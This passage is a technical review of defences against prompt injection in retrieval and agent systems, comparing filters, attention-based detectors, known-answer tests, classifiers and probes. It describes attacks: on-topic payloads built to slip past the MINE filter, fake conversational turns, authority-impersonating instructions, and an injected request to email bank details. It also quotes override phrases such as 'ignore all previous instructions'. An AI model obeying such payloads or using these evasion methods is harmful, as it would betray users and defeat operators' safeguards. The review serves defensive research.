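Across all three models, MINE's average ASR was between 0.43% and 1.56% on the two SQuAD sets and no higher than 1.02% on Inj-TriviaQA. Its highest ASR for any single attack was 3.31%, with the smallest model and the fake user message in long documents. MINE also reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack. On clean short documents, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 92.51% of questions correctly without MINE and 92.22% with it, a difference of two questions in 694.

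A simpler filter that keeps the five spans most similar to the question did worse than MINE. On short documents, its average ASR was 7.64% with the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.61% with Qwen3, compared with 0.55% and 0.46% for MINE. Its accuracy was 8 to 12 percentage points lower. Ranking by similarity therefore stopped most attacks, and MINE's scoring of spans as a set stopped most of the rest.

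The very low ASR on short documents is slightly puzzling. SQuAD paragraphs average five sentences, according to *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. If the 694 paragraphs are typical, keeping five spans removes little besides the payload, and it removes nothing when the paragraph and payload together make only five spans. The models therefore seem to have ignored some payloads that MINE kept, perhaps because they were instructed to use only the evidence. The comparison doesn't include that instruction with unfiltered text, so it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from the prompt's wording.

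Chen and colleagues developed the supervised remover that Phan and colleagues call INDIRECT-PIA. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of removing payloads. One classifies each sentence and deletes those that look injected, and the other trains a model to copy out the injected instruction so that the system can delete it. They trained their models only on bare instructions. In their own tests, the sentence-level version built on DeBERTa, a small classifier, removed 80% to 100% of payloads, depending on the wording and position.

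With INDIRECT-PIA, accuracy under the conversational attack was low for all three models, including the one mentioned earlier, at 4% to 18% on short documents and 20% to 26% on long ones. The two larger models answered less than 2% of these questions correctly with no defence, so INDIRECT-PIA lost them few correct answers. It stopped the hijacking without recovering the answer, probably because it removed the answer along with the payload. MINE kept accuracy above 82% in all these tests.

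RAGDefender, introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), makes the opposite assumption to MINE. It targets corpus poisoning, in which the planted passages often support the same false answer and therefore resemble one another. RAGDefender estimates the number of planted passages from how the retrieved ones cluster, then removes that many from the most similar pairs. With four planted passages for every legitimate one, it reduced Gemini's ASR from 89% to 2%. It took about 0.8 seconds per query and needed no GPU.

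A single injected payload has no similar copies for RAGDefender to match it with, and RAGDefender doesn't compare passages with the question when deciding what to remove. With the 70-billion-parameter model and long documents, ASR was higher with RAGDefender than with no defence, presumably because it removed legitimate text and left the payload. Under corpus poisoning, MINE would probably tend to keep the planted passages, because several passages that give the same false answer would fit both the question and one another.

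Prompt-based defences leave the payload in the prompt. Spotlight marks the retrieved text with delimiters, and Sandwich repeats the question after it. Sandwich worked well against bare instructions in long documents, with an ASR of 4.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the conversational attack raised this to 69.2%. Simple warnings were much less effective in longer documents. With a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, the ASR rose from 43.1% on short documents to 81.4% on long ones. MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for agents, runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden. It stopped most attacks but left accuracy lower than with no defence.

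Phan and colleagues also timed three of the defences with the 70-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, including the time to write the answer. On clean text, MINE took 0.52 seconds per short document and 0.78 per long one. Sandwich took 0.39 and 1.13 seconds, and INDIRECT-PIA took 0.93 and 2.06. They give no timing for an undefended system, but it should be close to Sandwich, which only adds a repeated question. By that estimate, MINE adds about 0.13 seconds to a short query and saves time on a long one because the model has less to read. Under the conversational attack, Sandwich slowed to 3.66 seconds on long documents because hijacked models wrote long replies. MINE took 0.75 seconds.

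### Payloads that fit the question

MINE depends on payloads being off topic. An attacker who can guess what users will ask can write an on-topic payload. The attacker already has a reason to match the topic, because the system has to retrieve the page before the payload can do anything.

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built pages to rank highly for particular scientific claims. Some repeated the claim's key words in the title or hidden metadata, some opened with a summary written for the query, and some copied a relevant abstract and added an instruction. With no filter, 85% to 94% of the pages reached the top ten, depending on the retriever. These pages don't necessarily defeat MINE, because the payload can still be a separate, irrelevant sentence on an otherwise relevant page.

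Payloads that resemble questions are a harder case. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier that combines a page's relevance with signs of search spam and instruction-like wording. It cut the number of hostile pages reaching the model by about 83%. But when the retriever combined two ranking methods, half of the pages whose payload was a question-like request about sentiment still got through. The classifier works on whole pages, so this result doesn't transfer directly to MINE, but an encoder is also likely to score a payload as relevant if it is phrased as a question on the user's topic.

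Phan and colleagues tested such an attack themselves, with an attacker who knows MINE's algorithm and all of its settings. MINE keeps or drops each span whole, so the attacker surrounds the instruction with on-topic text, worded so that MINE's splitter treats it all as one span. The attacker places one such span at each end of the document. The first is a rewrite designed to get past MINE, and the second uses a conversational lead-in.

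With the 70-billion-parameter model, MINE's ASR rose to 4.76% on short documents and 23.20% on long ones, with accuracy of 85.45% and 65.13%. Sandwich had an ASR of 16.28% on short documents and 39.77% on long ones. INDIRECT-PIA again had an ASR of zero, but it answered only 6.20% of questions correctly on short documents and 23.20% on long ones. MINE had the highest accuracy of the defences tested, and Phan and colleagues call it the only usable one against this attack, but a system that follows the attacker on nearly a quarter of attacked queries, as MINE's did with long documents, would be unacceptable for most purposes.

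One likely reason for the higher ASR on long documents is that MINE keeps more spans, so a payload has to rank among the top 40 instead of the top 5. Lowering k would exclude more payloads but also more evidence. An attacker who planted more spans, or searched automatically for wording that the encoder scores highly, could presumably achieve a higher ASR than the two hand-designed spans tested here did.

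An attacker can also write a payload that resembles its document without knowing about the filter. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) used a language model to write payloads in the professional vocabulary of 122 real documents, including company filings and medical abstracts. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 25.4% of them. *PARSE* didn't test MINE, but payloads like these weaken both of MINE's assumptions, because they are similar to the surrounding text and may be relevant to the user's task.

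Pai's results are also a reason for caution about MINE's long-document scores. In Pai's earlier tests on synthetic professional documents, paraphrasing the retrieved text cut ASR by 55% to 84%, but it had no measurable effect on real professional documents. A language model wrote most of the text in MINE's long documents, so results on real reports or manuals could be quite different.

### Questions that need more than a few sentences

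The question-answering tests suit a filter that keeps only a few spans. To build the long documents, Phan and colleagues selected questions that GPT-5.4-mini could answer from a single extracted passage, usually one sentence. This removed 206 of the 900 questions, and the short test used the same selection. When they had a model expand the documents, they also told it not to mention the answer anywhere else.

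The original datasets favoured keeping only a few sentences. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* reports that one sentence is enough for 92% of answerable SQuAD questions, and one or two are enough for 95% of answerable TriviaQA questions. High accuracy on these datasets shows that MINE can find a key sentence, but not that it can preserve evidence spread across a document.

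A summary needs text from throughout the document. If spans average 20 words, 40 of them contain about 800 words, or a fifth of one of the long documents. A request such as "summarise this report" gives the encoder almost no topic to compare the spans with, so the variance penalty would tend to favour spans about the document's main theme over a section on something else, such as legal risks. MINE also reorders the spans, which could put the events in a chronology or the steps in a set of instructions out of sequence. An operator could turn the filter off for summaries, but those requests would then need other protection.

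The variance penalty causes a more direct problem when answering a question requires combining several documents. Suppose the user asks where the designer of the Oriental Courts trained. One page names the designer, and another gives the designer's education without mentioning the courts. The second page has little in common with the question or the first page, so MINE may drop it. Kim and colleagues point out that legitimate passages for multi-step questions tend to be diverse, and RAGDefender uses a different grouping method for such questions. An operator could raise MINE's k or lower its α to keep more varied evidence, but either change would let payloads through more easily. Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA supply one document per question, so they don't measure this trade-off.

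Tables and code cause problems even earlier, when MINE splits the text. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that its splitter expects prose with standard punctuation. A table without full stops can become a single span. If one cell then contains a payload, MINE has to either keep the payload or discard the whole table.

This problem came up in tests of MINE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool outputs for AI agents. For these tests, the splitter also broke structured data at the commas between fields. This version kept spans in the top 80% by weight if their weight was more than 5% of the largest, rather than keeping a fixed number. It also left them in their original order, since reordering would have scrambled lists and fields.

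With these changes, MINE cut the ASR from 98.8% to 0.12% with Qwen3 and from 96.5% to 2.06% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These rates count only runs in which the agent's output followed the required format, and for Llama the share of such runs fell from 98.8% to 90.2%. RAGDefender did slightly better, with ASRs of 0.04% and 0.99%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the payload being a lone outlier. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a method that removes the most similar passages, so their adapted version may work differently from the original. The InjecAgent results suggest that relevance filtering can work on structured data, but an operator would probably need to adapt the splitter and selection rule to each format.

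A better splitter wouldn't help if the encoder can't identify the relevant text. The page that solves a programming problem may share few words or obvious ideas with the question. *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark of searches where recognising a relevant document requires reasoning, found that the best existing retriever scored only 24.3 out of 100. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

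*GEM* (2026) introduced an embedding model that raised the average to 29.1. The model scored 35.5 on LeetCode programming problems but only 2.8 on questions about Pony, a little-known programming language. Searching a whole collection is harder than choosing among spans that a retriever has already found, so these scores probably overstate the difficulty for MINE. They still suggest that on technical questions MINE could discard evidence the user needs, even when no one is attacking the system.

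## Can a model's attention or behaviour reveal an injection without training?

The filters described so far score the text itself. Other methods give the text to a language model and look for signs that a payload is taking effect. Attention Tracker and RAP-ID read internal signals during one forward pass, in which the model processes its prompt before writing anything. Known-answer detection and MELON let the model respond, then check what it does. None of the four needs a large collection of attacks, but their developers tested them mostly on short prompts and the tool outputs of AI agents, not on retrieved passages.

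### Attention to the trusted instruction

A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) studied the weights from the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the reply. In some heads, much of this weight normally falls on the trusted instruction but shifts to the planted instruction during an attack. The shift was larger for attacks that succeeded more often.

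Attention Tracker averages the weight on the trusted instruction over n chosen heads:

focus score = (1/n) × Σ (weight on the trusted instruction in each chosen head)

It flags the text if the score falls below a threshold. In the running example, the trusted instruction is the question about the Oriental Courts. Suppose the chosen heads put an average of 0.6 of their attention on the question when the page is clean and 0.2 when the page contains the shoe request. A threshold of 0.4 would catch the request.

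To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and used "Say" followed by a random word as the trusted instruction. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. They kept a head if its weights on the trusted instruction met this condition:

mean(clean) − 4 × SD(clean) > mean(attacked) + 4 × SD(attacked)

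SD is the standard deviation, so the rule keeps only heads whose clean and attacked weights are far apart. In Llama 3 8B, it kept about 3 of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). On the deepset collection, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all the heads. Replacing the 4 in the rule with a 5 lowered the AUROC to 0.869. This comparison used labelled attacks from a test set.

Hung and colleagues call the method training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) object in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that choosing the heads requires labelled examples. The method is borderline under the definition used here because it fits no weights but uses 30 labelled attacks to choose among a thousand heads. That is more tuning than MINE, which adjusts one parameter. An operator could at least set the threshold using only benign text.

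Hung and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data for tasks such as grammar correction. On deepset, the AUROCs were 0.97 to 0.99. The deepset texts come without a trusted instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied "Say xxxxxx", which a model can follow without using the data. In a RAG system, the model needs to use the data. When a clean passage contains the answer, the last token may attend strongly to it, which would lower the focus score and could cause a false alarm.

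Kawasaki and Lee repeated the deepset test after correcting a token-counting error in the released code and got an average AUROC of 0.97, so the error doesn't explain the good results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents doing tasks such as banking encounter payloads in the data they fetch, the average fell to 0.57, close to chance, with the five models ranging from 0.39 to 0.83. The average was 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.89 on the LLMail-Inject emails.

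The AgentDojo inputs were much longer than the deepset ones, and the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Length may not be the only cause, because the focus score fell only slightly when Hung and colleagues lengthened the data in their own test. AgentDojo's tool outputs also have a different structure. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo examples raised the average AUROC only to 0.62. In the smallest model, 41.7% of heads put more weight on the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of the pattern Attention Tracker relies on. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the poor result held for four of the five models.

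### Separating requests from takeovers

Attention Tracker can also raise many false alarms. In *RAP-ID*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran it with Qwen3-8B on harmless user prompts from AlpacaEval and Dolly, and it flagged 62.45% and 49.12% of them respectively. These prompts are themselves instructions, so it is unsurprising that attention shifts towards them. The rate would probably be lower on encyclopedia articles, but software manuals, which also contain instructions, could cause the same problem.

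RAP-ID tries to distinguish an ordinary request from an attempt to replace the operator's instructions. It calculates three signals for each token of the user's input:

- **Likeness** measures how closely the token resembles a system instruction. Each token has a key vector, which helps determine how much weight later tokens give it. Yang and colleagues averaged the key vectors from 50 system prompts and compared each new token with the result. Likeness is the cosine similarity minus a small margin, with negative values set to zero.
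- **Shift** is the token's attention to user text divided by its attention to the system prompt.
- **Risk** uses a list of about 2,000 words associated with violence, hate, crime and similar subjects. It combines the probability the model gives to these words with any sudden rise in that probability, and the rise counts four times as much.

The score for each token is:

score = 25 × likeness × log(1 + shift) + risk

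With Qwen3-8B, RAP-ID flags the input if any token scores above 0.566. Suppose the word "ignore" has a likeness of 0.06 and puts twice as much weight on user text as on the system prompt. The word scores 1.65 even with no risk, so RAP-ID flags the input. If it put a fifth as much weight on user text as on the system prompt, it would score 0.27 and pass.

Yang and colleagues chose the layers, margin and threshold using ordinary conversations and harmful requests that a model should refuse. These examples are labelled but aren't injections, so RAP-ID fits the definition of training-free better than Attention Tracker does. The table shows the share of inputs that each method flagged with Qwen3-8B.

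| Test set | Attention Tracker | RAP-ID |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (indirect injections) | 99.98% | 98.62% |
| InjecAgent (injections against agents) | 80.82% | 26.15% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 78.45% | 73.15% |
| S-Eval (unsafe prompts) | 87.32% | 65.48% |
| AlpacaEval (benign) | 62.45% | 1.35% |
| Dolly (benign) | 49.12% | 2.42% |

RAP-ID's false positive rate is much closer to usable than Attention Tracker's, but the choice of thresholds may explain part of the difference. On deepset, RAP-ID's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.876 with Qwen3-8B and 0.71 to 0.76 with three models from other families. Attention Tracker's AUROC averaged 0.97 in Kawasaki and Lee's test, though with different models. RAP-ID's false positive rate was also higher on other benign text. At a stricter threshold of 0.812, it flagged 6.0% of prompts from another version of the Alpaca data.

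Long passages could raise the false-alarm rate further. When Yang and colleagues removed the shift signal but kept the threshold, RAP-ID flagged 98.45% of the AlpacaEval prompts, so almost all of these ordinary requests must contain at least one token that looks somewhat like a system instruction. The shift signal keeps these tokens from raising an alarm, but tokens late in a long passage follow more user text, which would tend to increase their shift even if the passage is harmless. RAP-ID also bases its decision on the highest-scoring token, so every extra token is another chance for a false alarm.

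The errors that Yang and colleagues describe also matter for retrieval. RAP-ID missed short commands such as "Please unlock my front door." Yang and colleagues suggest leaving such commands to the controls on an agent's tools, but a polite request for a shoe advertisement is just as short and contains no risk words. RAP-ID also wrongly flagged a factual text about the firearm designer John Moses Browning, and a document collection may contain many such articles.

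### Testing with a known answer

Known-answer detection doesn't require access to a model's internal signals. *DataSentinel* (2025) gives a typical procedure. The operator generates a random seven-character key, then asks a model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the system flags the text. For example, the model should repeat the key when given a clean page about the Oriental Courts. If the page contains the shoe request and the model writes an advertisement instead of repeating the key, the system flags the page.

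This test needs no attack examples or threshold, but it catches a payload only if the payload stops the model from repeating the key. If the model prints the key and then writes the advertisement, the system treats the page as clean. The system also misses a payload that the testing model resists, even though a different model that writes the answer might obey it.

Hung and colleagues tested a version of known-answer detection that asks for the fixed word "HELLO" and uses the probability of that word as the score. On Open-Prompt-Injection, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.99 with four models but 0.27 with Gemma 2 9B, which means that "HELLO" was usually more probable when the text contained an attack. On deepset, the AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. An operator would therefore have to test the method on the model it plans to use. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*,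 Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) compared ten defences, including known-answer detection, and found that even the most effective detector missed a large share of injected texts in many cases.

A payload that changes how the model does the user's task is especially hard to catch by checking whether the model leaves out a secret key. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested payloads that pretend to come from someone in authority, such as a conference committee asking for a paper to receive a high score. With Llama 3.1 8B and no defence, these succeeded in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. A request to rate a paper highly gives the model no reason to leave out the key. In a RAG system, an instruction to mention a shoe brand whenever someone asks about the Oriental Courts could pass the test for the same reason.

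### Rerunning without the user's task

MELON also replaces the user's task, but it keeps the original run for comparison. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if a payload has taken control of an agent, the agent's next tool call, such as sending an email, should depend little on the user's request.

At each step, MELON runs the model twice. The normal run receives the user's request and everything that has happened so far. The masked run receives only the collected tool outputs, with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON turns the tool calls from both runs into short descriptions and compares their embeddings. If a call from the normal run has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one from the masked run, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

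Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's agenda, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the user's bank details to an attacker. The masked run follows the instruction and calls the email tool. If the normal run makes the same call, MELON stops it. The normal run may summarize the agenda before it follows the instruction, so MELON also compares its calls with those the masked run made at earlier steps. If the normal run never follows the instruction, the calls don't match and the agent can continue.

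Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 AgentDojo attack cases with four styles of payload. With GPT-4o, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 16.06% to 0.24%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 69.08% to 58.78%. The ASR was 0.95% with o3-mini and 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. MELON needs no labelled attacks for training, and changing the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference to the ASR.

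With GPT-4o and no attacks, MELON had an FPR of 9.28%, or nine false alarms. In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, but an operator whose users rely on such requests would still see them as false alarms.

MELON is poorly suited to a RAG system that only writes answers, because there are no tool calls to compare. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 72.73% worked through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. The shoe advertisement would work the same way. Zhu and colleagues tried including the reply text in the comparison, but the ASR in one test rose from 0.95% to 17.33%. False alarms are also likely in question answering, since a summary of the page about the Oriental Courts and a correct answer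 to the user's question would both name the designer. This may partly explain why MELON reduced accuracy in the question-answering tests described earlier.

### Cost and position in the pipeline

Attention Tracker and RAP-ID need access to a model's internal signals, which usually means running an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware. If that model also generates the answer, they can use the forward pass that the system would run anyway, as a perplexity filter can. However, they give a result only after the model has processed all the passages. Attention Tracker gives one score for the whole prompt, so the operator would have to score passages separately to find which one to remove. RAP-ID scores individual tokens and could identify the passage, but the model would still have to process the shortened prompt.

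The forward pass also needs extra memory, because Attention Tracker's current code stores the attention weights between every pair of tokens in every head. In Kawasaki and Lee's test, this raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The extra memory grows with the square of the input length, so ten passages of 512 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, would need over 90 GB. The method uses only the last token's weights, so storing only those would avoid most of the extra memory, but Kawasaki and Lee leave that to future work.

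An operator who uses a closed model would have to run a separate open model for these checks. On an Nvidia A10 GPU, Yang and colleagues measured 219 milliseconds per input for RAP-ID and 491 for Attention Tracker. Their throughput figures imply inputs of about 512 tokens, so at the same rate RAP-ID would take about three seconds for 7,000 tokens, although a faster GPU or a smaller model would reduce this. Even allowing for the difference in hardware, that is a long delay for a first-pass filter when MINE adds a fraction of a second.

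Known-answer detection and MELON work with closed models because they need only the model's output. Zhu and colleagues object that known-answer detection raises an alarm only after an attack may have succeeded. This is true if the operator adds the test to the user's live request, but the operator can avoid it by running the test in a separate call before the answering model sees the text. Testing ten passages separately takes ten extra calls, though each needs only a short reply. Testing them together takes one call but doesn't identify the hostile passage. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. Its masked run can run alongside the normal one, which limits the delay but not the cost.

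## What do supervised classifiers gain from labelled injections?

Each detector described so far relies on a property that its builder expected injections to have, such as odd wording, irrelevance or a strong effect on the model's attention. The builder of a supervised classifier instead labels texts as injected or benign and uses an optimiser to find whatever separates the two groups. This can give high recall on attacks like those in the training set, with little compute per passage. But the optimiser will use any difference between the groups, including ones unrelated to injection.

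### How a classifier is made

Most released classifiers start from an encoder that has already learned general language patterns from unlabelled text. The builder adds a small output layer that gives each text two raw scores, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and converts them into probabilities. During training, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the labelled texts:

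loss = −log p(correct label)

Suppose the page with the shoe request has the label "malicious". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and the page has much more influence on the next adjustment. After training, the operator sets a probability threshold, often 0.5.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a standard example of a supervised classifier. Its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on Microsoft's DeBERTa encoders. The 86 million figure excludes the table of word vectors, which held another 192 million parameters in the first Prompt Guard, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page. Meta trained both versions on public collections of web text, user prompts and known attacks, plus synthetic injections and data from attacks on earlier versions.

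Meta also added a second term to the loss, based on a quantity called energy:

energy = −log(exp(benign score) + exp(malicious score))

Energy is strongly negative when either raw score is large. Penalising strongly negative energy on benign texts stops the model from growing ever more confident about the benign texts it has seen, which should help it classify unfamiliar ones. On Meta's private benchmark, recall at a 1% FPR rose from 21.2% for the first version to 97.5% for the larger new one, while AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta credits the new loss, but the company also expanded the training data and narrowed the definition of an attack, which may explain part of the improvement.

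The narrower definition matters a lot for retrieval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first Prompt Guard, which had separate labels for jailbreaks and for instructions embedded in third-party data. Meta dropped the second label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes the security system Meta builds around the classifier, explains that such attempts are repetitive and full of recognisable patterns. These patterns include formatting that imitates a model's internal prompt, so the classifier might catch the shoe request because of its fake user message, but the same request in plain prose falls outside the label.

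In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the 86-million-parameter version on InjecAgent with GPT-4o as the agent. The classifier cut the ASR from 38.6% to 0.1% when the payloads included an order to ignore all previous instructions, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when they did not.

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 512-word passage has roughly 700 tokens and needs two segments, which gives the classifier twice as many chances to raise a false alarm. The classifier may also miss a payload that straddles a boundary unless the segments overlap. The sample code for another classifier, PIGuard, truncates the text instead, which leaves anything past the limit unchecked, including a payload at the end of a passage.

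### Flagging harmless text for its words

Attack datasets contain the word "ignore" far more often than ordinary text does, so a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as evidence of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls the resulting false alarms over-defence. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged a user's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and that most of the model's attention was on "ignore".

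Li and Liu built NotInject to measure the problem. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a benign collection. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the rest. There were 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Each of the four open-source classifiers they tested flagged more than 40% of these harmless sentences.

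More trigger words can mean more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested general safety classifiers on the same sentences. One classifier, Granite, flagged 2 sentences with one trigger word (1.8%) and 12 with three (10.6%). Two other classifiers showed smaller increases.

Li and Liu's own classifier, InjecGuard, also uses a DeBERTa encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version under its current name, *PIGuard*. They began with 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections. These came from 20 public datasets, except for 435 examples generated in formats that the datasets seldom covered, such as CSV files. They trained a first model and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the model flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of injection. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts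 containing one, two or three of these tokens, and added the texts to the training data.

This method takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to guess which words cause trouble. Li and Liu report an average accuracy above 83% across benign texts, attacks and NotInject, 30.8% better than the next-best open-source classifier. But testing tokens separately can't reveal phrases or document formats that cause false alarms only when taken as a whole. This may be one reason PIGuard still flagged almost 30% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test.

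### Reading the question with the passage

A classifier can't determine from the passage alone whether an instruction serves the user's purpose. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in a manual for a disk utility but not in a news report. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* presents nokast-secureRAG, a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters that reads the question and the retrieved text together. The model writes a short explanation, then labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious.

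Larger models supplied the training data, in a process called distillation. A teacher model with 35 billion parameters wrote 5,233 question-context pairs, some with attacks in the context. A 120-billion-parameter model from another family then labelled each pair without seeing the teacher's label. The two models agreed on 95.0% of pairs, and only those pairs went into training. Fine-tuning on 3,835 of them took 14.6 minutes on a desktop machine.

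The table compares this result with those of other detectors on 659 test records. The "both correct" column covers 120 pairs of contexts that share a sentence, which is harmless in one and an attack in the other. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both contexts correctly. Times are per item in large batches.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Both correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
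| Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% | under 1 ms |
| Same 0.5B model, not fine-tuned | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% | 55 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% | 88 ms |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% | 6 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% | 13 ms |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% | 37 ms |

Fine-tuning turned a nearly useless detector into the best one in the comparison. However, the comparison favours it because the same teacher model wrote its training and test data, and both contain the same attack templates, including one in which the model is told it is now "DevMode". The public classifiers were not trained on text from this teacher.

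The question also contributes less than the design suggests. Without it, recall was still 98.7%, and the FPR rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, a difference of about four of the 342 safe records. The 120 shared-sentence pairs are better evidence that the question helps, but ProtectAI v2 got more than half of them right without seeing any question, presumably because the text around the shared sentence indicated the answer.

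PoisonedRAG is a benchmark for a different threat, corpus poisoning, so its passages state false facts but contain no instructions. The fine-tuned model flagged 0.7% of 300 such passages, compared with 14.3% before fine-tuning. Its training data had a category called "poisoning", but those examples still contained instructions, so the model learned to detect instructions.

The model is also slow. A single request took a median of 404 milliseconds, or 293 with faster serving software, mostly because the model writes about 36 words before giving its label. An operator can process ten passages in one batch, but the batch takes at least as long as a single request. The filter would add at least about 0.3 seconds to every query on that hardware. Training the model to give only the label should help, but nobody has tested how much that would reduce accuracy.

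### Probes on a model's hidden states

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises the list at every layer. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(injected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant term. Training changes only w and b, not the language model.

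In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with unrelated instructions inserted, and chose the layer that worked best on held-out examples. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe had an average FPR of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks. It took 0.033 seconds per text, about three times as long as a small classifier. No layer worked well in a version of Llama without instruction training, which suggests that the probe detects something models learn during that training.

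The clean texts in these tests came mostly from question-answering and reading datasets, whose documents rarely contain instructions. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions. Its labels separate text with an added instruction from text without one, so it can mistake a recipe or an installation guide for an injection.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual training data for probes in AI agents confounds the presence of an injection with position and length. These probes reuse the agent's own forward pass, and the paper notes that Anthropic runs them across many of its products. The training data usually comes from attacked runs in AgentDojo. Steps where the agent has just read an injection count as positive, and all other steps in the same runs count as negative. The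 confound arises because injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98. When they compared each attack with a clean twin, the same step of the same task without the injection, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. A standard probe, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in applications it had been trained on.

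To address this, they added matched negatives, which are benign examples that share the attack's incidental features. For each attack in one common format, they added a clean twin and a look-alike that keeps the formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. They also added the attacker's requests as plain text, labelled as attacks, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives medians over six open models, with the same kind of probe trained on each dataset.

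| | Familiar apps, standard data | Familiar apps, matched | New apps, standard data | New apps, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks caught, strict threshold | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

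Across the six models, false alarms on clean twins in familiar applications fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. The kind of benign example mattered more than the number. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut these false alarms from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean steps from elsewhere in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

The strict threshold in the last row flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. Most clean twins score below it with either dataset, so much of the difference in false alarms disappears. The improvement therefore matters most to an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5. The share of plain-text attacks caught in new applications falls from 89% to 58%, which is a real drawback because payloads such as a polite request for a shoe advertisement have no special formatting.

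Training with the matched negatives also helped a simple word-counting classifier that doesn't use a model's hidden states. In familiar applications, it flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data and 4% when trained with the matched negatives, so the problem was the standard training examples rather than the use of hidden states.

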